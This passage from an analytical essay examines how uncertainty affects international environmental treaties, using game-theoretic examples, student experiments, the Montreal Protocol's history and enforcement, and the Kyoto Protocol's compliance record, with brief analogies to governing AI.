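which means when n is more than 5. With six members, a seventh state gets 4.5 by joining and 4.2 by staying out. Each new member adds to the penalty on those still outside, so the rest follow. Once all ten have joined, a state that left would get 6.3 instead of 7.5.

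The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but the small treaty is still stable. When the treaty has three members, an outsider gets 2.1 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so a treaty that starts with three members stays at three. Negotiators can avoid this outcome by having the treaty enter into force only once six states have ratified it. No state then has to make cuts until there are enough members to draw in the rest.

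The penalty also has to be at least about 0.17 per member, because below that even nine members together could not make the tenth state join.

The example so far assumes that members lose nothing by penalising outsiders, but trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. If each member lost 0.5 for every outsider it penalised, each of six members would lose 2 by penalising four outsiders, more than half of the 3.5 it gains from the treaty. Members might then quietly drop the penalty, and outsiders who expected that would ignore the threat. If everyone believes the threat, members lose nothing because they never have to carry it out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone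 layer, which restricted trade with outsiders, is the usual example of such restrictions succeeding.

Penalties can also keep states in a treaty that leaves them all worse off. Suppose scientists find that each cut is worth only 0.2 to every state, not 1. With all ten cutting, each state now has a net loss of 0.5. But a state that left alone would gain 1.8 from the other nine states' cuts and lose 2.7 to penalties, a net loss of 0.9, so none would do so. The parties would have to agree to end the treaty together. A treaty that relies on strong penalties therefore especially needs a relaxation condition, a term that loosens the limits once the parties have met some agreed test.

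### When fear of catastrophe holds a treaty together

The catastrophe threshold turned the ten-state example into a coordination game without the need for a penalty, because a state that refused to cut would bring the catastrophe on itself. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that a treaty that includes every state is self-enforcing if states know where the threshold is and the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it.

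In the intermediate case, the catastrophe is bad enough that states want to avoid it together, but not bad enough to stop each of them from free-riding. Barrett finds that this case arises because cuts also reduce ordinary, gradual harm. A state that stops cutting still gets the gradual benefits of everyone else's cuts, so it loses less by stopping.

This changes if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the number of cuts needed to avoid the catastrophe could be anything from one to ten, each equally likely. A state's own cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would reduce the state's payoff by 10, this is worth 1 to the state. But apart from its effect on the catastrophe, the cut reduces the state's payoff by 1.5. The state therefore refuses to cut whatever the others do, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The states still have as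 much reason as before to want a treaty, since each would get 7.5 if all ten cut and −10 if none did.

A narrower range can rescue the treaty. If the number of cuts needed is somewhere from six to ten, each cut within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fifth, which is worth 2. This is more than 1.5, so if the other nine states cut, the tenth will too. In general, if X is the cost of the catastrophe to each state, c the cost of a cut, b the ordinary benefit a state gets from its own cut, and W the width of the range, states can hold to the safe outcome only if

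W ≤ X / (c − b)

In the example the limit is 10/1.5, or about 6.7.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If each state might lose either 5 or 15, with equal chances, a risk-neutral state acts exactly as it would if the loss were certain to be 10. Barrett concludes that threshold uncertainty makes cooperation more necessary without making it easier to achieve. He finds that it hardly matters whether the threshold's probability distribution has thin or fat tails.

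Taken literally, Weitzman's dismal theorem implies that the world should always spend more to reduce a danger, however much it has already spent. Barrett points out that the same would then be true of each country alone. Every country would make enormous efforts whatever the others did, and they would hardly need a treaty. Countries don't behave like this about climate change. Barrett's own model limits how bad the catastrophe can be, and free-riding reappears.

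States' behaviour can also change the odds of disaster over time. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, model a sudden jump in environmental damage whose likelihood depends on what states do. They find that this kind of uncertainty may increase participation and, if the jump is large enough, can even sustain full cooperation. An unknown threshold therefore defeats only those treaties in which each state's own contribution makes too little difference to the danger to be worth its cost.

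### Testing the theory on students

Economists and biologists have tested these games with students playing for real money. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave six players €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. If all six gave €2 a round, each would keep €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody gave anything. Only five of the ten groups reached the threshold, even though the players knew exactly what it was.

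Barrett thinks the players missed the target mainly because they could not communicate, let alone make a treaty. His analysis shows how a treaty could have helped. If all six players join, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five cut their total contribution to €84, or €16.80 each. The deserter then has to contribute the missing €36 and keeps only €4, which is €16 less than it would have kept by staying but no worse than letting the group miss the target. The five members keep €23.20 each, so the cut is in their own interest and the deserter should believe they will make it. This works only if the five can commit to €84 before the deserter decides. Barrett justifies that assumption by the rule that states must keep their treaties.

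Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about the size of a loss made little difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for triggering it made cooperation collapse. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they tested how much threshold uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse, in an experiment with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten.

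Each player had €11, enough to buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20 that they could not spend, so nobody could end up owing money. Before buying chips, the players proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges about their own contributions.

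An expensive chip pays back €0.05, so its net cost to the buyer is €0.95. By the formula above, a group should be able to sustain the safe outcome only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a known threshold of 150 chips and four ranges centred on 150. A computerised spinning wheel determined the actual threshold after the players had paid, with every value in the range equally likely.

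| Possible threshold | Width of range | Groups, out of ten, that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range widened to 140–160, every group suffered it. In the widest range, one group lowered its chance of the loss by 7%. Most players there bought either no chips or just the ten cheap ones. Yet each player would have gone home with €30 if all had bought every chip they could, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

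When the threshold was known, players mostly used their pledges to say what they would do, and then did it. Where the theory predicted failure, they chose their pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. A government that sees other states announce ambitious targets should ask whether those states would still want to meet them if every other state met its own.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, notes that players cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if its location is uncertain, than when there is none. Their extra effort may still be too small to avoid crossing it.

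The experiments with students are good evidence that the incentives in the model can move real people in the predicted direction, and that a fairly small change in uncertainty can have a large effect, but they are poor evidence of how often treaties would succeed. Eight groups out of ten avoided the loss, but this does not mean that eight treaties in ten would work. The students were equal in wealth and power, played the game for real only once and risked €15. States differ enormously, deal with each other for decades and can offer trade or threaten sanctions over unrelated matters, all of which might help them cooperate, but they also have elections, lobbies and military rivals, which might not help.

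The experiments also did not test deep uncertainty. The students knew the lowest and highest possible thresholds, and that every value between them was equally likely. A government may know neither the range nor the probabilities. For the polar ice sheets, Barrett and Dannenberg cite a scientific estimate that the threshold lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a wide range even though scientists have studied the danger closely.

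### The veil of uncertainty

Another line of research suggests that ignorance can help negotiators. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people who can't tell how a rule will affect them will tend to choose one that is fair to everyone, since they might end up in anybody's position. They called this lack of foresight the veil of uncertainty. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) explains that people behind this veil, unlike the choosers Rawls imagined, may know their own place in society but can't predict how an institution will affect their interests over time.

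Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states create institutions for some shared problems but not for others that look similar. He later applied the veil of uncertainty to environmental treaties, suggesting that states may agree more easily before they know who will win or lose. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, formally modeled the idea with three countries. They concluded that countries are more likely to form a coalition if they negotiate early, and that better scientific information may do harm.

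Suppose three states are considering a treaty on cuts. Each unit cut by any state is worth 1 to one of them, 2 to another and 3 to the third, but nobody yet knows which state is which, so each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. Cutting by y units costs a state y²/2. If all three join, the best plan is for each to cut by 6 units, which gives each an expected gain of 18. A state that left would save by cutting less itself, but the other two would also cut less, so its expected gain would still be 18. No state gains by leaving, so the treaty holds, but only just.

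Now suppose that before negotiating, the states learn how much each would benefit from cuts. If all three joined and cut by 6 units each, the state with the smallest benefit would get 18 units of cuts worth 1 each but lose 18 by making its own cuts, so it would gain nothing. It could gain 10.5 by staying out. Without it, the state with the middle benefit would gain 9.5 from a treaty with the remaining state and 10 from having no treaty, so it would stay out too. The three states would then act alone and gain a total of 29, instead of the 54 they could have gained together.

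The veil matters much less if the winner can pay the loser. In the full treaty, the state with the largest benefit gains 36, compared with 22.5 if it left. It could give 12 to the state with the smallest benefit, and both would be better off staying. Finus and Pintassilgo show that with suitable payments, learning first can produce larger treaties than staying ignorant, provided there are enough states and their interests differ enough. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) reach much more favourable conclusions about learning when they allow such payments in a climate model with very different regions. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended Na and Shin's three-country model to any number of countries and found that the timing of negotiations made no significant difference. Na and Shin's original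 result is therefore less robust than its fame might suggest.

Whether uncertainty helps a treaty also depends on what the states are uncertain about. Finus and Pintassilgo distinguish between uncertainty about who will benefit and uncertainty about how large everyone's benefits will be. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth either 1 to each of three states or 3 to each of them. The states remain alike after they learn which is true, so the treaty holds either way. Knowing the value also lets them cut a little when the danger is small and a lot when it is large, which raises each state's average gain from 18 to 22.5.

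In Kolstad's model, revised for publication in 2007, shared uncertainty can raise the total gain from a treaty even as it reduces membership. In the ten-state example, suppose a cut is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.3 to every state. If the states find out which before joining, the stable treaty has three members in the first case and nine in the second, or six on average. If they never find out, they go by the average benefit, 0.65, and the treaty has four members. If they join first and find out before deciding on their cuts, it has only three. But when the states never find out, the four members cut in both cases, and the total gain to all ten states averages 16, compared with 13.5 if they find out before joining and about 11 if they find out after. The two models give different results on whether shared ignorance helps, partly because states in Kolstad's model can only cut fully or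 not at all, so they can't adjust their efforts to what they learn, as states in Finus and Pintassilgo's model can.

The historical evidence that Kolstad reviews gives less support to the idea that a veil of uncertainty helps countries cooperate. The economist Richard Cooper studied the history of agreements to control infectious diseases and found that countries rarely cooperated until they largely agreed on how the diseases spread. While they disagreed about which measures worked, they had little reason to accept the costs. Similarly, Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett compared ten models of the world economy and showed that governments that coordinated their economic policies using the wrong model could end up worse off than if they had not cooperated.

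### Which effect is stronger

A government negotiating a treaty may know neither where the danger begins (threshold uncertainty) nor who will gain from a limit (the veil of uncertainty). Threshold uncertainty matters more when fear of catastrophe is the only reason states keep the treaty. The students in the Magdeburg experiment failed whenever the range of thresholds was too wide, and hiding the winners and losers would not have helped them, because they had identical costs and benefits and so no reason to fight over who would gain.

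The veil of uncertainty matters more when something else keeps states in the treaty. With a penalty of 0.3 per remaining member, a state that leaves a ten-member treaty loses 2.7 to save 1.5, wherever the threshold is. States still have to agree on terms, which is easier before they know their own positions. A state that already expects to bear most of the cost is not behind the veil and will need a payment or other concession to join.

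Arrow and Fisher's result gives a state deciding alone a reason to avoid irreversible commitments until it knows more. In 2005, Kolstad drew nearly the opposite lesson for negotiations. He argued that the prospect of learning can be a reason to agree sooner, since delay may lead to a worse agreement, but that this doesn't justify stricter limits than the costs and benefits support. A revocable treaty would let a government follow both pieces of advice.

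Whether delay helps or harms depends on what researchers are likely to discover first. If they will soon show which states stand to lose from a limit, and those states can't be paid to accept it, negotiators should settle the terms before then. If they will soon locate the threshold precisely, a treaty that would collapse today might hold in a few years. But Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may come too late to leave many options, or be too unreliable to narrow the range of possible thresholds enough. They recommend that negotiators look for ways to enforce a climate treaty that work even while the threshold is unknown, such as trade restrictions.

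## Ozone: binding limits before the science was settled

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of a group of industrial chemicals while scientists were still arguing over how much damage the chemicals had done. Supporters of early commitment cite this treaty most often.

### From a hypothesis to a framework convention

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then starts a cycle:

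Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* recounts that Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC spray cans before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. Many American consumers stopped buying the sprays. In 1976, US regulators announced a ban on most of them, which took effect in 1978. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration, called it a case of "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps.

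Schmidt's argument comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions for maximin. The regulators had no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome was terrible, and people gave up very little, because a pump or another propellant worked nearly as well. The argument also illustrates Sunstein's complaint that maximin is most convincing when the precaution requires little sacrifice. It would have been less convincing for refrigeration, which was much harder to give up than hairspray.

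In 1976, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC emissions, if they continued at a steady rate, would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. The Academy's estimate rose to over 15% in 1979 and fell to 2–4% in 1984. A government that had waited for the estimates to settle would have become more worried and then much less worried, without being any closer to certainty.

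In March 1985 states concluded the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework convention that committed them to research, data sharing and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted everyone to ban CFC spray cans, as they had largely done already. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little at first because its factories had spare capacity. The two sides could only agree to keep negotiating.

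### What negotiators knew in 1987

Two months after the convention, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or in solar activity. An American expedition in 1986 concluded only that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role". A second expedition was still flying instruments through the hole when the negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it.

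By then, scientists knew that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere, that they lasted for decades and that chlorine destroys ozone. Their models consistently showed that ozone would decline if CFC use kept growing. Scientists disagreed about how large the decline would be, whether it had begun outside Antarctica, and how badly extra ultraviolet light would harm crops and sea life. Although the negotiators had only a very uncertain estimate of the harm, the mechanism was well understood, and the danger easily met Gardiner's requirement that the worst outcome be realistic.

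About two dozen states and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. Within weeks, the second expedition reported that ozone had collapsed exactly where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was abundant. In March 1988 the US Senate unanimously approved the protocol. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, announced its results. It attributed the hole mainly to CFCs and found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by roughly 2–3% since 1969.

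### How the protocol works

The original limits covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Richer parties had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then reduce them to 80% of those levels from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They agreed only to a freeze on halons. The protocol would take effect once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

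The agreed cuts were too small to stop chlorine in the upper atmosphere from rising, even if every state had joined. However, the negotiators had included a way to change the limits quickly. Parties can "adjust" the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, by consensus or, if that fails, by a large majority. An adjustment takes effect without ratification about six months after formal notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer states.

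The parties base these decisions on assessments that the protocol requires at least every four years. Three panels cover ozone science, the environmental effects of ozone depletion, and technology and economics. The Ozone Secretariat's *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2023) combined the main findings of all three for the parties. The technology panel matters as much as the scientific ones because a party asked to accept an earlier deadline wants to know whether its factories could meet it.

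Parties have used adjustments almost entirely to tighten limits, since most of the scientific news was bad. When a limit proved too strict for a particular use, such as asthma inhalers, they granted an exemption. The protocol is good evidence that states can agree in advance to strengthen a treaty as they learn, but it provides little evidence about whether they would relax one after good news. A party can leave with a year's notice once it has been subject to the limits for four years.

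The protocol also restricts trade with non-parties. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them. Later, parties also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Without these rules, producers could have moved to a country outside the treaty and kept selling to its members. Each new member made staying out more costly, and a penalty that grows this way can lead the remaining states to join. The rules exempted any non-party that could show it was keeping the limits.

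The threat alone was not enough for poorer countries, which had caused little of the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. The protocol let developing countries with low CFC use delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer states pay the extra cost of compliance for developing countries. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

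Every country has now ratified the protocol. It is hard to separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the fund, because so many states joined that members rarely had to impose the restrictions. The timing of China's and India's ratifications suggests that the fund was decisive for at least some of the largest holdouts.

### Producers and substitutes

American chemical companies opposed limits for years and cut back their research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. By 1986 their position had changed. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could develop substitutes in roughly five years if there was a market for them, and the main American industry group endorsed an international limit. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann points out that American producers already faced national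 rules that their European competitors did not. If regulation was coming anyway, they preferred rules that applied to everyone.

Ten days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes then appeared faster than the industry had predicted. Electronics firms, for instance, found they could clean many circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesign the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Grundmann notes that countries were soon exceeding targets that had looked ambitious.

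So the limits helped lower their own cost, because few companies would have spent heavily on replacing a cheap and effective product unless they expected governments to restrict it. But the chemists' problem was also manageable. They needed gases with similar physical properties that did less harm to ozone, and they already knew of some candidates. A treaty can create demand for a safer substitute even when no one is able to invent one.

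### Precaution or ordinary cost-benefit analysis?

Morris counts the protocol as the first complete application of the precautionary principle to the global environment. The preamble supports this reading, since it refers to "precautionary measures". The parties also did what Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration would recommend five years later.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, has a less heroic explanation. He argues that the United States pushed for the protocol because its own cost-benefit analysis overwhelmingly favoured it, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate change looked like a bad deal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and that halving CFC use would reduce this to about 200,000. Sunstein gives the agency's estimates of what the protocol was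 worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States should have made the cuts even if nobody else did. Sunstein concludes that the protocol did not present a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the countries that mattered most. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts would bring it another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost.

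But these precise numbers rested on very uncertain models. Analysts had to forecast CFC use, ozone loss, ultraviolet light and cancer rates over more than a century, then put a price on each death. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer responding to Sunstein, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all, though mainly with climate change in mind.

The reply is fair, but the estimated benefits of cuts by the United States alone were 65 times the costs. The Academy's forecasts of ozone loss had varied by a factor of about eight, and the cuts would still have been worth making if the harm were eight times smaller than the EPA expected. Suppose that either the EPA's estimate was right or the cuts would have had no benefits. Cuts by the United States alone would then have been worthwhile if the chance that the estimate was right exceeded 1.5%. For cuts by all parties, the figure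 is 0.6%. By 1987 few atmospheric chemists would have put the chance that low.

The weakest point is the discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts the later it comes. Sunstein acknowledges that the analysts chose a relatively low one. At 2% a year, $100 of benefit in a century is worth about $14 today. At 5%, it is worth 76 cents, about an eighteenth as much. A sceptic who used the higher rate and assumed an eighth of the harm would have reduced the total for benefits that far off by a factor of about 145. A reduction that large would reverse the case for acting alone, but not quite the case for a treaty that everyone kept.

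Grundmann objects on historical grounds, denying that cost-benefit analysis was the reason for the American position. In his account, officials at the EPA, NASA and the State Department allied with scientists and the United Nations Environment Programme, and overcame resistance from the White House. He also credits luck and politics elsewhere, including the election of Greens to the German parliament, which helped change the European position. Britain opposed strict limits until after Montreal, citing the uncertain science, but the rest of the European Community outmanoeuvred it.

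Grundmann relies heavily on Benedick's memoir, *Ozone Diplomacy*. But Benedick also describes a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which he regarded as an important help to his side during the dispute within the administration. It found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer far outweighed the costs of controls, despite the uncertainties. Sunstein is probably wrong to treat this study as the main cause, since the alliance was pressing for strict limits before it appeared. The study does seem to have removed the best argument against those limits.

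The protocol was therefore both precautionary and a good bargain, which makes it weak evidence for maximin. On the EPA's figures, the United States could lose at most $21 billion by cutting, but over $1.3 trillion by refusing. Cutting was the better choice under maximin, minimax regret and expected value, so a government didn't have to choose between them. The case does show that deep uncertainty about the size of a danger need not delay a treaty when the precaution is cheap enough. It doesn't show whether states would accept a binding limit that made them give up a large share of what they hoped to gain, because the protocol didn't require that.

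### Results

The parties have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat's November 2026 count. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of these substances high above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

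The hole's size varies too much with the weather for any single year to be a good test. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. A year later, a powerful ring of polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026). One of the scientists involved estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

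According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. In November 2026 NOAA still expected recovery later this century.

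An exemption in the protocol may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The limits don't cover chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the study that such use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, this would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to roughly 2073. Recovery without the delay would then come in about 2066, so the study must be measuring it differently from the assessment that gave 2040 for most of the world.

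Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment to phase them down, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Because HFCs were new to the protocol, the parties could not use the faster adjustment procedure. By WMO's count, 164 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025, leaving more than thirty that had not.

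The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of it. In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. They inferred this from air samples at remote stations, where the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

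The parties' own reports had not revealed the cheating. Scientists caught it because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and spreads round the world, whereas a secretly trained AI model would leave no such trace. Even with this trace, they took six years to notice the cheating, and they could locate the source only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind.

Many regions still have no such stations. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed building more, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. They also discussed HFC-23, because the amount in the atmosphere does not match the emissions countries report. HFC-23 is a by-product of chemical manufacturing and one of the most potent greenhouse gases the protocol covers. The parties asked the scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged one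 another to share measurements voluntarily.

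## Climate: from a framework convention to national pledges

Climate negotiators first followed the ozone model, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol five years later. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol never bound some of the largest emitters. In 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which every state instead sets its own target.

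### Precaution without limits

Under Article 3.3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), parties "should take precautionary measures" against climate change. Like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration (1992), the article rules out scientific doubt as a reason for delay. It also calls for cost-effective climate policies, so it supports far less than the near-unlimited sacrifice that Weitzman's dismal theorem later implied.

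The science was very uncertain at the time. In 1990 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. It thought detecting the human effect beyond doubt would probably take at least another decade. A government could accept Article 3.3 and still argue that waiting for cheaper technology was more cost-effective.

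Article 4.2 is only slightly more specific. Richer states "shall adopt" policies to limit their emissions and must report on them, but returning emissions to 1990 levels is only an "aim". The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* notes that the convention contains no targets or timetables for cuts. European governments had wanted them, but the United States had refused. The United States then became the first industrialised country to ratify, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and almost every other state followed. Negotiators had gained nearly universal membership by leaving out targets and timetables, and drafters of the UN framework convention on AI that some people now want could do the same.

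Precaution also cost much more for climate than it had for ozone. Coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy, and no company was offering to replace them within five years.

### Kyoto

In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for the richer states but no new ones for developing countries. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required the richer states to bring their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008–2012. The European Union's target was an 8% cut, the United States' was 7%, and Canada's and Japan's were 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level.

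Negotiators had a fair reason for exempting poorer countries, which had caused little of the problem and needed energy to develop. But in July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound rich states unless it also set limits for developing countries over the same period. The senators also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate for approval, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

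Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The benefits were low partly because emissions elsewhere would have kept growing. Kyoto alone could not have prevented severe warming. Joining would therefore have made the worst case worse by adding the cost of the cuts, so even maximin favoured refusing.

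The American refusal nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect. The protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including richer states that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, leaving only 47% among the others. Once the United States had refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

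Canada did ratify, but its emissions kept rising. In 2009 they were about 17% above the 1990 level, so to reach its target it would have had to cut them by a fifth or buy credits from other countries. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, and put the cost of staying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the five-year period ended.

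Canada faced no penalty. A party that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus another 30%, in the next period. But each state negotiated its own target for that period and could decline to have one. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no second target. The states that took one produced only about 15% of the world's emissions.

### Compliance and depth

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took part fully had formally met their obligations. Only nine had emitted more than their targets allowed, and they made up the difference with credits. Together the 36 beat their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

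Most of this success had little to do with the protocol. About 2.2 billion tonnes of the surplus was "hot air", meaning emissions that Russia and other former communist countries were allowed to produce but did not, because their economies had collapsed in the early 1990s.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) had warned against reading too much into such records, arguing that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued that states keep most of their treaties, that most breaches come from unclear terms or a lack of capacity, and that penalties therefore matter little. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger gains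 but also gives each member a stronger incentive to cheat.

A small calculation shows how quickly the temptation grows. Suppose each tonne a state cuts is worth 1 to that state, and cutting y tonnes costs it y²/2. Acting alone, the state would cut one tonne, since that maximises y − y²/2. A treaty that required a one-tonne cut would have perfect compliance and achieve nothing. If the treaty requires d tonnes beyond that, a state that goes back to one tonne gains

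d²/2

as long as the others don't react. A penalty of 2 is enough to hold a treaty with a depth of 2, but a depth of 4 needs a penalty of 8. Doubling the depth therefore requires four times the penalty.

Kyoto required much more of some states than others. Canada had to cut its emissions by about a fifth. Russia did not have to cut at all, because its emissions were about a third below the 1990 level, and it had spare allowances to sell. The United States and Canada faced some of the deepest cuts, and neither was bound when the commitment period ended. This is what Downs and his colleagues would have expected of a treaty with no real penalties.

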